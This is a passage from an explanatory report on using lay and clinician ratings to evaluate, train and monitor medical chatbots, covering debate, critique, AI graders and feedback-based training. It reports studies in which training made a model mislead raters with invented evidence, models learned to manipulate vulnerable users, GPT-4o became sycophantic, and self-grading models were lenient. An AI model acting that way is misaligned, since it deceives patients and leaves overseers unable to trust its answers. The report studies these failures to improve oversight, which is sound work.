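In the first experiment, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both options. The arguments made no clear difference overall, but they helped on questions the model got wrong.

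The second experiment gave people far more time. The 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each answer online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Such a list might have prompted the man on warfarin to look up the two drugs together. Where GPT-4 was wrong, specialists judged that at least one question on the list would likely lead a non-expert in the right direction.

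The list didn't help, since people who had it scored 73% and people without it scored 74%. After some 1,700 hours of research, both groups were about as accurate as if they had trusted GPT-4 blindly. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

These results may understate how well lay people can judge medical answers. They combine medical questions with questions about law and Lojban, and a warning about two common drugs is much easier to find than a rule of Lojban grammar. The researchers also reworded many questions to stop people finding the answers by searching for the exact text, whereas a patient can search for the names of his medicines.

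### Debates between two models

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. Each model is instructed to win, so it benefits from exposing the other's errors. If one model argues that the man can safely take ibuprofen, the other's best reply is that the combination can cause serious bleeding. Objections like this let a lay reader learn of omissions he couldn't spot himself.

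A debate also always gives the reader a contradiction to notice. Denecke and Gabarron's participants had one, but a patient with a single answer does not. Debate still depends on the true side being more convincing to someone who doesn't know the subject, and researchers have to test whether it is.

Studies of AI debate usually compare it with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half of the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison using claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The 68 judges were members of the public, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. They could question the models, which had access to published sources. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while the single adviser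 lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

The paper's abstract also mentions a 15.2% improvement for people with mainstream views. That figure compares their final accuracy after a debate with their final accuracy after hearing the single adviser, whose advice had made them less accurate. Debate itself raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points.

An adviser that is wrong half of the time is a weak baseline for debate. According to the published figures, people reached the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser argued for it and 37% of the time when the adviser argued against it. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 95% of the time, about 82% of their final answers would be right, compared with 70% for debate. An adviser that was right about 70% of the time would match debate.

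A patient might therefore do better to listen to one good chatbot than to judge a debate. Debate is better for catching a chatbot's errors, because people resisted only 37% of the false arguments made by a single chatbot. But debate would also produce many false alarms. If 5% of answers were bad, and judges were right 70% of the time about both good and bad answers, only about 11% of their objections would be correct.

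### Why reading comprehension may be a special case

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most impressive result for debate. Human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read but the models could. They scored 60% without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. In earlier research, people who could read the stories scored 89%. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

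In this experiment, the story was enough to answer every question. The judge lacked only the relevant passage, and software marked each quotation that matched the text, so debaters couldn't pass off invented ones. No single text answers every medical question. A model arguing for ibuprofen could truthfully quote a trial in which the drug proved safe, without adding that nobody in the trial took warfarin. If the other model pointed this out, the judge would have to decide whether it mattered, which takes some of the medical knowledge he lacks.

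Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested how much the benefit of debate depends on hiding a text from the judge. They used weaker AI models in place of human judges on nine tasks. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. It also beat a judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it had little or no such advantage on the other tasks, which included science, mathematics and logic.

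Debate did have one benefit for oversight. When Kenton and colleagues let the models choose which answer to defend, judges found a single adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. In a debate, they accepted fewer of the wrong choices, but also slightly fewer of the right ones.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) returned to human judges and used no hidden text. Across several experiments, 507 people read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 and then judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology.

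| Human judges | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after | Debate: before | Debate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues (COVID-19) | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues (science and technology) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

The 16-point gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks. The judges in the debate group started at 41%, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to begin with a false belief about the topic. Tossing a coin would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. The percentages imply that the group had 92 judges, so the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%. On balance, debate changed people's minds in the right direction, but it may have left their accuracy little better than chance.

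Combining people's judgments helped more. When Carro and colleagues pooled answers into group votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. A company that uses lay panels would do better to collect separate votes than to have panelists discuss the answers.

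### One critique instead of a debate

Patients are unlikely to read several rounds of argument about a medical answer, and results from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggest they may not need to. In programming and logic puzzles, one model proposed an answer, a second said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged the answer. Most of the benefit came from the second model's opening critique, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.

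The critique helped in three of the five combinations of models, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without checking them.

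A good medical model could easily be a better critic than a lay reader, but the harder part is for the reader to check the model's claims. A judge can test an objection to a computer program by working through an example, but a woman who takes an ACE inhibitor can't test a claim about her kidneys that way. She could look it up, although the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study looked up a lot and still didn't beat GPT-4. Elasky and colleagues say their result has not yet been tested where software can't verify the answer.

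### Models that grade medical answers

A developer could also have a model do the grading instead of people, as HealthBench normally does. This works poorly for DISCERN. Blackman and colleagues had three ChatGPT models score 42 web pages that researchers had already scored by hand, and agreement with the researchers' scores was weak to moderate. The models scored poor pages too high and good pages too low, and detailed instructions helped only modestly.

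The models' scores also varied from run to run. When Blackman and colleagues had them score the same page ten times, the highest and lowest totals differed by 17.5 points on average and by as much as 43. The usual DISCERN bands are about 12 points wide, so a page could be rated "fair" on one run and "excellent" on another. Averaging the runs made the scores steadier but did not bring them closer to the human ones. Some of the mismatch may come from the human scores, since human raters also disagree when using DISCERN.

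Models have also had trouble detecting omissions, which lay readers need help with most. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether answers to patients' questions were complete. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the models ranked them correctly between 49% and 66% of the time, depending on the model, the instructions and the set of answers. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Even with the models' help, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

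The upper end of that range may be too high, because it comes from HealthBench, where another model produced the reference verdicts by comparing answers with physicians' criteria. On the other set of answers, which clinicians marked themselves, the best result was 56%. The graders were Llama 3.3, GPT-5 Mini and a medical model called OpenBioLLM. None of them is close to the strongest models of late 2026, so newer graders may do better.

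Even when a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they named the same omission only 24.6% of the time, and 30.2% of the time their reasons had nothing in common. For example, both found fault with an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model wanted advice on when to stop exercising and seek care. In most false alarms, the model objected to the absence of something that the clinician considered inessential. In most of its misses, it showed no awareness of the problem at all. (Another model sorted these reasons into categories, so the percentages are approximate.)

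AI graders do much better when answers are short and there is a known correct one. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used medical students' fill-in-the-blank flashcards. Ten physicians, who could see the correct answers, marked models' answers to 200 of the cards. The best AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the majority of the others (kappa of 0.694 versus 0.709).

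Four of the five models that graded their own answers were more lenient than models from other companies or families, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Most of the model graders also rarely declined to give a verdict. The typical physician declined for 3% of answers to the easiest questions and 14% of answers to the hardest, while Gemini 3 Flash never declined. A lay person who asks a chatbot to check its own answer should therefore expect a favourable verdict, with no sign that the question was too hard for it.

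Checking an answer against a known answer carries a further risk, because a grader can miss a dangerous mistake when the wording is close. The two answers about ibuprofen and kidneys, for instance, differed only by the word "not". *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 for agreement between medical experts and a model grader. The experts focused on errors that mattered clinically or changed the meaning, while model graders relied more on how closely the wording matched the reference answer.

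### Doctors who followed wrong advice

AI assistance can make people more accurate on average while still leading some of them to abandon a correct answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer and sources from an AI system called CORA and could change their response. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

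Before giving a final answer, the doctors also judged whether CORA's sources supported what it had said. What they did next depended heavily on that judgement:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

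CORA was right more often when its sources seemed to support its answer, so they were a reasonable guide. But most doctors who had been right switched to CORA's wrong answer when a source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign supportive sources at random. Doctors who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources generously, so the table can't show that the citations changed their minds.

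The doctors also did no better than CORA alone. CORA was right on about 87% of the 192 questions for which the paper gives enough detail. The doctors' accuracy of 82.6% covers more questions, so the comparison is rough, but the participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were also less accurate than the model helping them.

Lay people probably don't resist wrong advice better than dermatologists do in their own field. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, members of the public who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued against it. The dermatologists kept theirs in 65% of the cases where CORA was wrong. That gap doesn't measure the value of medical training, because the questions were different and only Rahman's adviser was instructed to persuade.

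Lay people might also gain more from help than doctors, since they start with more wrong answers to correct. Chanda and colleagues' study can't show whether they would, because no lay people took part and patients may not open the sources. Those who do may find them hard to use. If a chatbot cited a real trial showing that ibuprofen relieves knee pain, the man on warfarin could read the summary, see that it matched the advice, and still not know that the trial had excluded people like him.

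## How far can lay ratings be used to train and monitor medical AI?

Most lay people who rate AI answers have no instrument, checklist or second model to help them. They press a button or pick one of two answers, and a developer uses the result.

| Kind of lay rating | What people do | What developers use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise preference | Choose the better of two answers | Training, and comparing versions of a chatbot |
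| Reaction | Press thumbs-up, thumbs-down or a heart | Training, and trials of a new version on some users |
| Public leaderboard | Put a question to two models and vote for one | Ranking models, and sometimes training |
| Complaint | Report a bad answer | Finding faults after release |

Errors matter more in ratings used for training than in complaints. A complaint can lead someone to read the answer and decide what went wrong, but training ratings can change millions of later answers without anyone reviewing those answers.

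### How approval can rise without accuracy

Training on ratings usually works like this:

1. People rate a sample of answers.
2. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings, because people can't rate every answer that training requires.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring kinds of answer more often, then repeats the process.

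A chatbot can be trained on lay ratings without anyone checking the medical content at any step. If raters notice accuracy, the chatbot becomes more accurate, but if they also like warmth, length or being agreed with, it learns those too. Early in training, its score and accuracy may rise together as it stops making obvious mistakes. Later, the easiest way to raise the score may be to make wrong answers more convincing.

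*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied a small language model that answered questions about long passages. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right, and they earned more for correct decisions. After the model was trained with a reward model built from human judgements of similar answers, raters approved its answers 6.0 percentage points more often, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, raters approved 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions.

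Approval also rose, by 9.4 points, when the reward model was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. The model was far weaker than current chatbots, and a stronger one might have improved its accuracy more easily. But the raters, unlike patients, had a passage in front of them that contained the answer.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tried something similar with users of Meta's chatbot. They trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores correlated at 0.95 with how often users gave hearts.

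The team then trained two versions on this score and on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. The version with the lower weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, with little loss of helpfulness. The version with the higher weight received 28% more, but its helpfulness fell further. Safety scores fell in both. When this training went too far, the chatbot ended messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

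The heart score also tended to penalise appropriate refusals, which is a particular problem in medicine. A man who wants quick relief from knee pain may not give a heart to a chatbot that tells him to avoid ibuprofen and phone his clinic.

Training on user feedback can also harm a few users while most notice nothing. Williams and Carroll trained models on feedback from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with the rest.

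Training a model to sound warmer can make it less accurate, even when no ratings are involved. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models on them. Errors on medical exam questions rose by 8.6 percentage points. Across four kinds of question, the gap in errors between the warm and original models was wider when the user also stated a false belief or expressed sadness. Two models trained on colder versions of the replies did about as well as the originals or better, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the added errors.

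A developer who rewarded empathy because patients like it could therefore make answers less accurate. Rewarding accuracy as well can prevent this, but someone has to measure accuracy separately.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

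OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

Users' approval misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It released the update because of users' positive response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

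The release finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched early use, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

User feedback therefore probably helped cause the fault and also helped expose it. Thumbs-up ratings rewarded agreeable replies one at a time, while people watching the release could see the overall pattern. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the fault to too much focus on short-term feedback.

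The case doesn't show how much damage the thumbs data did, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't report whether medical answers became less accurate. But a patient convinced he needs antibiotics for a cold might well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with him, even though that answer serves him badly.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

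A calculation shows how much accuracy a developer can gain from an imperfect score. Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest lay score. Han and colleagues used a version of this method in training, with reward models scoring four answers at a time.

Assume that accuracy and lay scores both follow bell curves, that the 16 answers are independent, and that accuracy rises in a straight line with the score. The highest of 16 scores is then about 1.77 standard deviations above average, and the expected gain in accuracy is

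gain = correlation × 1.77

| Correlation between score and accuracy | Gain in score | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 0.37 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 0.13 | 1.77 | 0.23 |

All gains are in standard deviations. The correlations come from the website studies. The correlation was 0.62 for consumers using DISCERN, and would have been 0.37 for the same consumers if the sites had been half as varied. The correlation between publishing criteria and false statements was 0.13. Nobody knows the equivalent correlation for thumbs-up ratings of medical answers.

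If lay ratings correlate with accuracy at 0.62, the chosen answer is on average as accurate as one at the 86th percentile, but at 0.13 it is only at about the 59th. The developer can't tell from the lay scores which case applies, because the scores rise by 1.77 standard deviations in both.

Choosing from more answers doesn't make up for a weak score. At 0.13, choosing from 1,000 answers would gain about 0.42, less than the 0.56 a perfectly accurate judge would gain by choosing between two.

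Sixteen answers from one chatbot may also be much more alike than 24 websites from different publishers. That would lower the correlation, as in the middle row, and make each standard deviation a smaller difference in accuracy. If the answers varied half as much in accuracy as the websites, the gain of 0.65 standard deviations would equal only about 0.32 standard deviations on the websites' scale.

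The calculation is too optimistic for training because it assumes a fixed correlation between ratings and answer quality. Training can produce new kinds of answer that raters misjudge more often, which can't happen when ratings are only used to choose between finished answers. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, training on an automatic stand-in for human ratings raised approval by 14.3 percentage points but barely raised correctness, even though the human ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with correctness.

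### Finding 20 wrong answers in 1,000

Monitoring is a different problem because the aim is to find the bad answers among many good ones. Suppose that every answer is plainly right or wrong, that 20 of 1,000 are wrong, and that lay raters have 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity. People achieved similar rates when Denecke and Gabarron asked them directly about accuracy, in a test that was easier than real life.

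| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right answers | 196 | 784 | 980 |
| **Total** | **208** | **792** | **1,000** |

Only 12 of the 208 flags (5.8%) are correct, so a developer who penalised every flagged answer would penalise about 16 good answers for each bad one.

The same flags would still help a clinician decide what to read first. She would find 12 errors in the 208 flagged answers, compared with about four in 208 chosen at random. The other eight errors would be in unflagged answers, so she couldn't assume that those were safe.

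The number of flags is also a poor measure of whether a chatbot is improving. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training the model reduced the share of its wrong answers that raters caught from 59% to 35%. If sensitivity in the table fell from 60% to 35%, lay raters would catch seven wrong answers instead of 12, and total flags would fall from 208 to 203. A company might mistake this small drop for improvement, although the chatbot would give as many wrong answers as before and raters would miss more of them.

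### How often are AI answers unsafe?

The 2% error rate in that example is an assumption. Measured rates are mostly higher and depend heavily on the models, the questions and the definition of harm.

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues had physicians check chatbots' answers to 222 requests for advice, such as how to treat a baby's fever. In *Dr. GPT Will See You Now, but Should It?* (2025), Mingole, Majumdar and colleagues collected 212 answers through a university competition. The competition offered a $1,000 prize to the participant whose entries physicians rated most harmful, so some participants may have been trying to get bad answers.

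More recent studies have tested newer models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. For *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) wrote or collected 150 patient questions about breathing and lung problems, a third of them about emergencies.

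| Study | Models | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draelos and colleagues | Late 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Advice that could harm someone who followed it | 5.0% to 13.5% |
| Mingole and colleagues | Autumn 2024, mostly Gemini 1.5 Pro | Harm rated 3 or more on a scale of 0 to 5 | 32.7% overall |
| *WHBench* | 22 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Any unsafe statement or omission about women's health | 12.8% to 90.8% |
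| Wu and colleagues | Tested up to mid-2026 | Potential for severe harm | 2.9% to 24.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | July 2026: ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 | Major safety error | 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% |

Some of the spread comes from how strictly researchers treated omissions. In Wu and colleagues' study, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors, and the automated grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of the cases, a higher share than for any model's advice.

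None of these figures is the base rate for ordinary use, because researchers chose questions where mistakes matter. The 2024 results also don't describe current chatbots, and even the July 2026 tests didn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health answers in which the company's automated monitors flagged at least one factual problem fell by 71% in two months. As errors become rarer, a smaller share of the answers that lay people flag will contain one.

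### Who should rate what

Lay people should rate the qualities they can judge, and clinicians should rate the rest. When many answers to the same question need checking, a rubric can replace some of the clinicians' work, if clinicians have tested it for gaps.

| Quality | Main rater | A suitable question |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Lay people | Which sentence did you have to read twice? |
| Relevance | Lay people | Does this answer what you asked? |
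| Ability to act on the advice | Lay people | What would you do next, and could you do it? |
| Accuracy | Clinicians or a tested rubric | Is each medical claim right? |
| Omissions | Clinicians or a tested rubric | What does this patient need to know that is missing? |
| Urgency | Clinicians | How soon does this person need care? |

Google divided the work in roughly this way when it tested Med-PaLM in 2022. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, nine clinicians rated the answers using 12 questions about matters such as scientific consensus, errors, omissions and harm. Five lay people in India rated only how well each answer addressed the intent of the question and how helpful it was. Their instructions described a helpful answer as one that, for example, lets the user draw a conclusion or see what to do next.

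The study compared Med-PaLM's answers to 140 consumer questions with answers by clinicians and by Flan-PaLM, the general model that Google had adapted to make Med-PaLM.

| Share of answers | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay raters: helpful | 60.6% | 80.3% | 91.1% |
| Lay raters: addressed the question's intent | 90.8% | 94.0% | 95.9% |
| Clinicians: matched scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
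| Clinicians: contained inappropriate or incorrect material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |
| Clinicians: left out something important | 47.2% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Clinicians: could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |

Clinicians and lay people each found a shortcoming in Med-PaLM that would be easy to miss from the other group's ratings alone. Lay people rated Med-PaLM's answers much more helpful than Flan-PaLM's, but they weren't asked about incorrect material, which clinicians found just as often in both. Clinicians judged that Med-PaLM's answers agreed with scientific consensus about as often as other clinicians' answers did, but lay people still found the clinicians' answers more helpful. Only one clinician and one lay person rated each answer, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

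Google kept separate questions for lay raters when it evaluated Med-PaLM 2. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, lay people rated Med-PaLM 2's answers as clearly more helpful and relevant than Med-PaLM's. When physicians rated answers to the same 140 questions one at a time, they found significant differences on only three measures. The new answers were also longer, with a median of 794 characters compared with 565.5. A developer with only the lay ratings could not tell whether lay people were responding to real improvements that the physicians' test was too small to detect or liked the extra detail.

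Clinicians should rate urgency because mistakes about it are serious and can look reassuring. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that OpenAI's consumer health tool, launched in January 2026, recommended too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies tested. In Xiao and colleagues' July tests, the three chatbots underestimated the urgency of 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk questions. A patient who doesn't know that his symptoms are an emergency may be relieved to read that he can wait, and give the answer a high rating.

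### What patients know that clinicians don't

Lay ratings are still important when clinicians judge accuracy. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators, who follow a developer's guidelines, may not share the priorities of ordinary users. A clinician reading an answer also doesn't know whether the patient can afford the treatment, get to the clinic or read small print.

Models often overlook patients' social circumstances, which include money, insurance and access to care. In *WHBench*, which tested 22 models, between 0.7% and 19.1% of answers met the criterion on these circumstances, depending on the model. Clinicians can write a criterion like this, but patients can immediately point out obstacles in their own lives, such as not having a car.

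Patients also know facts about themselves that the chatbot failed to ask for. The most common problem in Draelos and colleagues' study was failure to ask about the patient's history. Developers could ask users, "Is there anything about your health that this answer didn't take into account?" The man on warfarin might mention his blood thinner, even if he doesn't know it matters, and software or a clinician could then catch the interaction.

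But people can know the facts without knowing what they mean. Several of the chatbots in that study suggested giving water to infants, which can be fatal. A mother who asks about her constipated baby knows his age, but she may not know that giving him water is dangerous at that age.

There is little direct evidence that lay raters spot problems clinicians miss. Med-PaLM's lower helpfulness scores suggest they might, but the study didn't identify what the lay raters had noticed.

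### Checking lay ratings against a random sample

A developer can measure the error in lay ratings by having clinicians check a random sample of answers without seeing those ratings. The sample must come from all answers, including those that nobody rated. People who press a rating button are unusual, so a sample of only the answers they rated would show only how reliable those people are.

Suppose the 1,000 answers in the earlier table are such a sample. The clinicians' verdicts reveal that lay raters have 60% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which means they wrongly flag 20% of good answers. The developer can then correct the share of flags in a larger set of similar answers:

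true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

If lay raters flag 20.8% of the larger set, the estimate is (0.208 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.02, or 2%.

When errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. The same flags would imply an error rate of 4.4% if the false alarm rate were really 19%, and an impossible rate below zero if it were 21%. The developer would do better to rely mainly on the clinicians' own count. Finding 20 errors in 1,000 answers gives an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%.

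Lay ratings can make that estimate more precise, but how much depends on their correlation with the clinicians' verdicts. With unlimited lay ratings and the best statistical adjustment, the number of answers clinicians must check for the same precision falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. In this example the correlation is 0.14, so clinicians would check about 2% fewer answers. For a quality where lay and clinician scores correlated at 0.62, they would check 38% fewer.

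Flags are more useful for choosing which answers clinicians read. Suppose clinicians can check only 208 of the 1,000 answers, and they read 104 flagged answers and 104 unflagged ones. They should expect to find about six errors among the flagged answers and one among the unflagged. Because they read half of the flagged answers but less than a seventh of the others, they must count each flagged error twice and each unflagged error about 7.6 times, which gives an estimate of roughly 20 errors in total. If they read only flagged answers, they would have no way to estimate how many errors the lay raters missed, which in this case is eight.

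Clinicians need to repeat the check after each major round of training, since training can change which errors lay people notice. Otherwise the developer would correct new ratings with an outdated estimate of lay raters' sensitivity.

Wu and colleagues similarly checked an automated grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians. The grader matched models' advice to a list of actions that physicians had already rated. Its agreement with the physicians was 0.804 on weighted kappa, slightly above the 0.784 between the physicians. OpenAI has also had physicians review more than 700,000 example answers, although it doesn't describe them as a random sample of live conversations.

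Wu and colleagues point out that random samples are poor at finding rare disasters. If one answer in 10,000 is lethal, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. Complaints can come from any conversation, so they may reveal a fault that the sample misses. But Draelos and colleagues warn that patients may discover that advice was dangerous only after acting on it, and that nobody is likely to search the chat history after a catastrophe. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of safety.

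### How good a standard are clinicians?

This arrangement depends on clinicians being right more often than lay people, and often enough to correct the chatbot. The second condition is becoming harder to meet. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models outscored people on tests of diagnosis and treatment decisions.

In their own experiment, 101 US generalist physicians wrote treatment plans, not just diagnoses, for the specialist cases. Access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' scores, but they still scored lower than the best models working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that the AI had given them. Adding all of the AI's recommendations to their plans would have raised their scores above the AI's, evidently because the physicians knew some things that the AI's recommendations left out.

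Physicians, too, now often prefer AI answers to those of other physicians. In side-by-side comparisons, they favoured Med-PaLM 2's answers over physicians' answers on every measure except inaccurate or irrelevant content, or eight of nine. OpenAI reports that by June 2026, a panel of physicians had rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those of physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI.

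A clinician whom an AI outperforms can still rate its answers, because people can judge work they couldn't have produced. But she may mark down a correct answer that goes beyond her knowledge, and she may be swayed by presentation. Med-PaLM 2's answers were more than twice as long as the physicians', and its developers acknowledge that this may have helped its ratings.

Clinicians also disagree about safety when the question is broad. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study from Nigeria, clinicians' agreement on the safety of health advice reached a multi-rater kappa of only 0.44 to 0.50. They may have differed in how much risk they would accept or how many precautions they expected.

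More specific questions help. Wu and colleagues asked panels of three physicians, including at least two specialists, to rate individual actions such as ordering a test or starting a drug. When an action was clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues fixed the reference standard for each question before collecting any answers, so a persuasive answer couldn't change it. A third senior physician settled certain disagreements.

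When a strong model and a clinician disagree about a fact, the developer should therefore check the guideline or the original research rather than assume the clinician is right.
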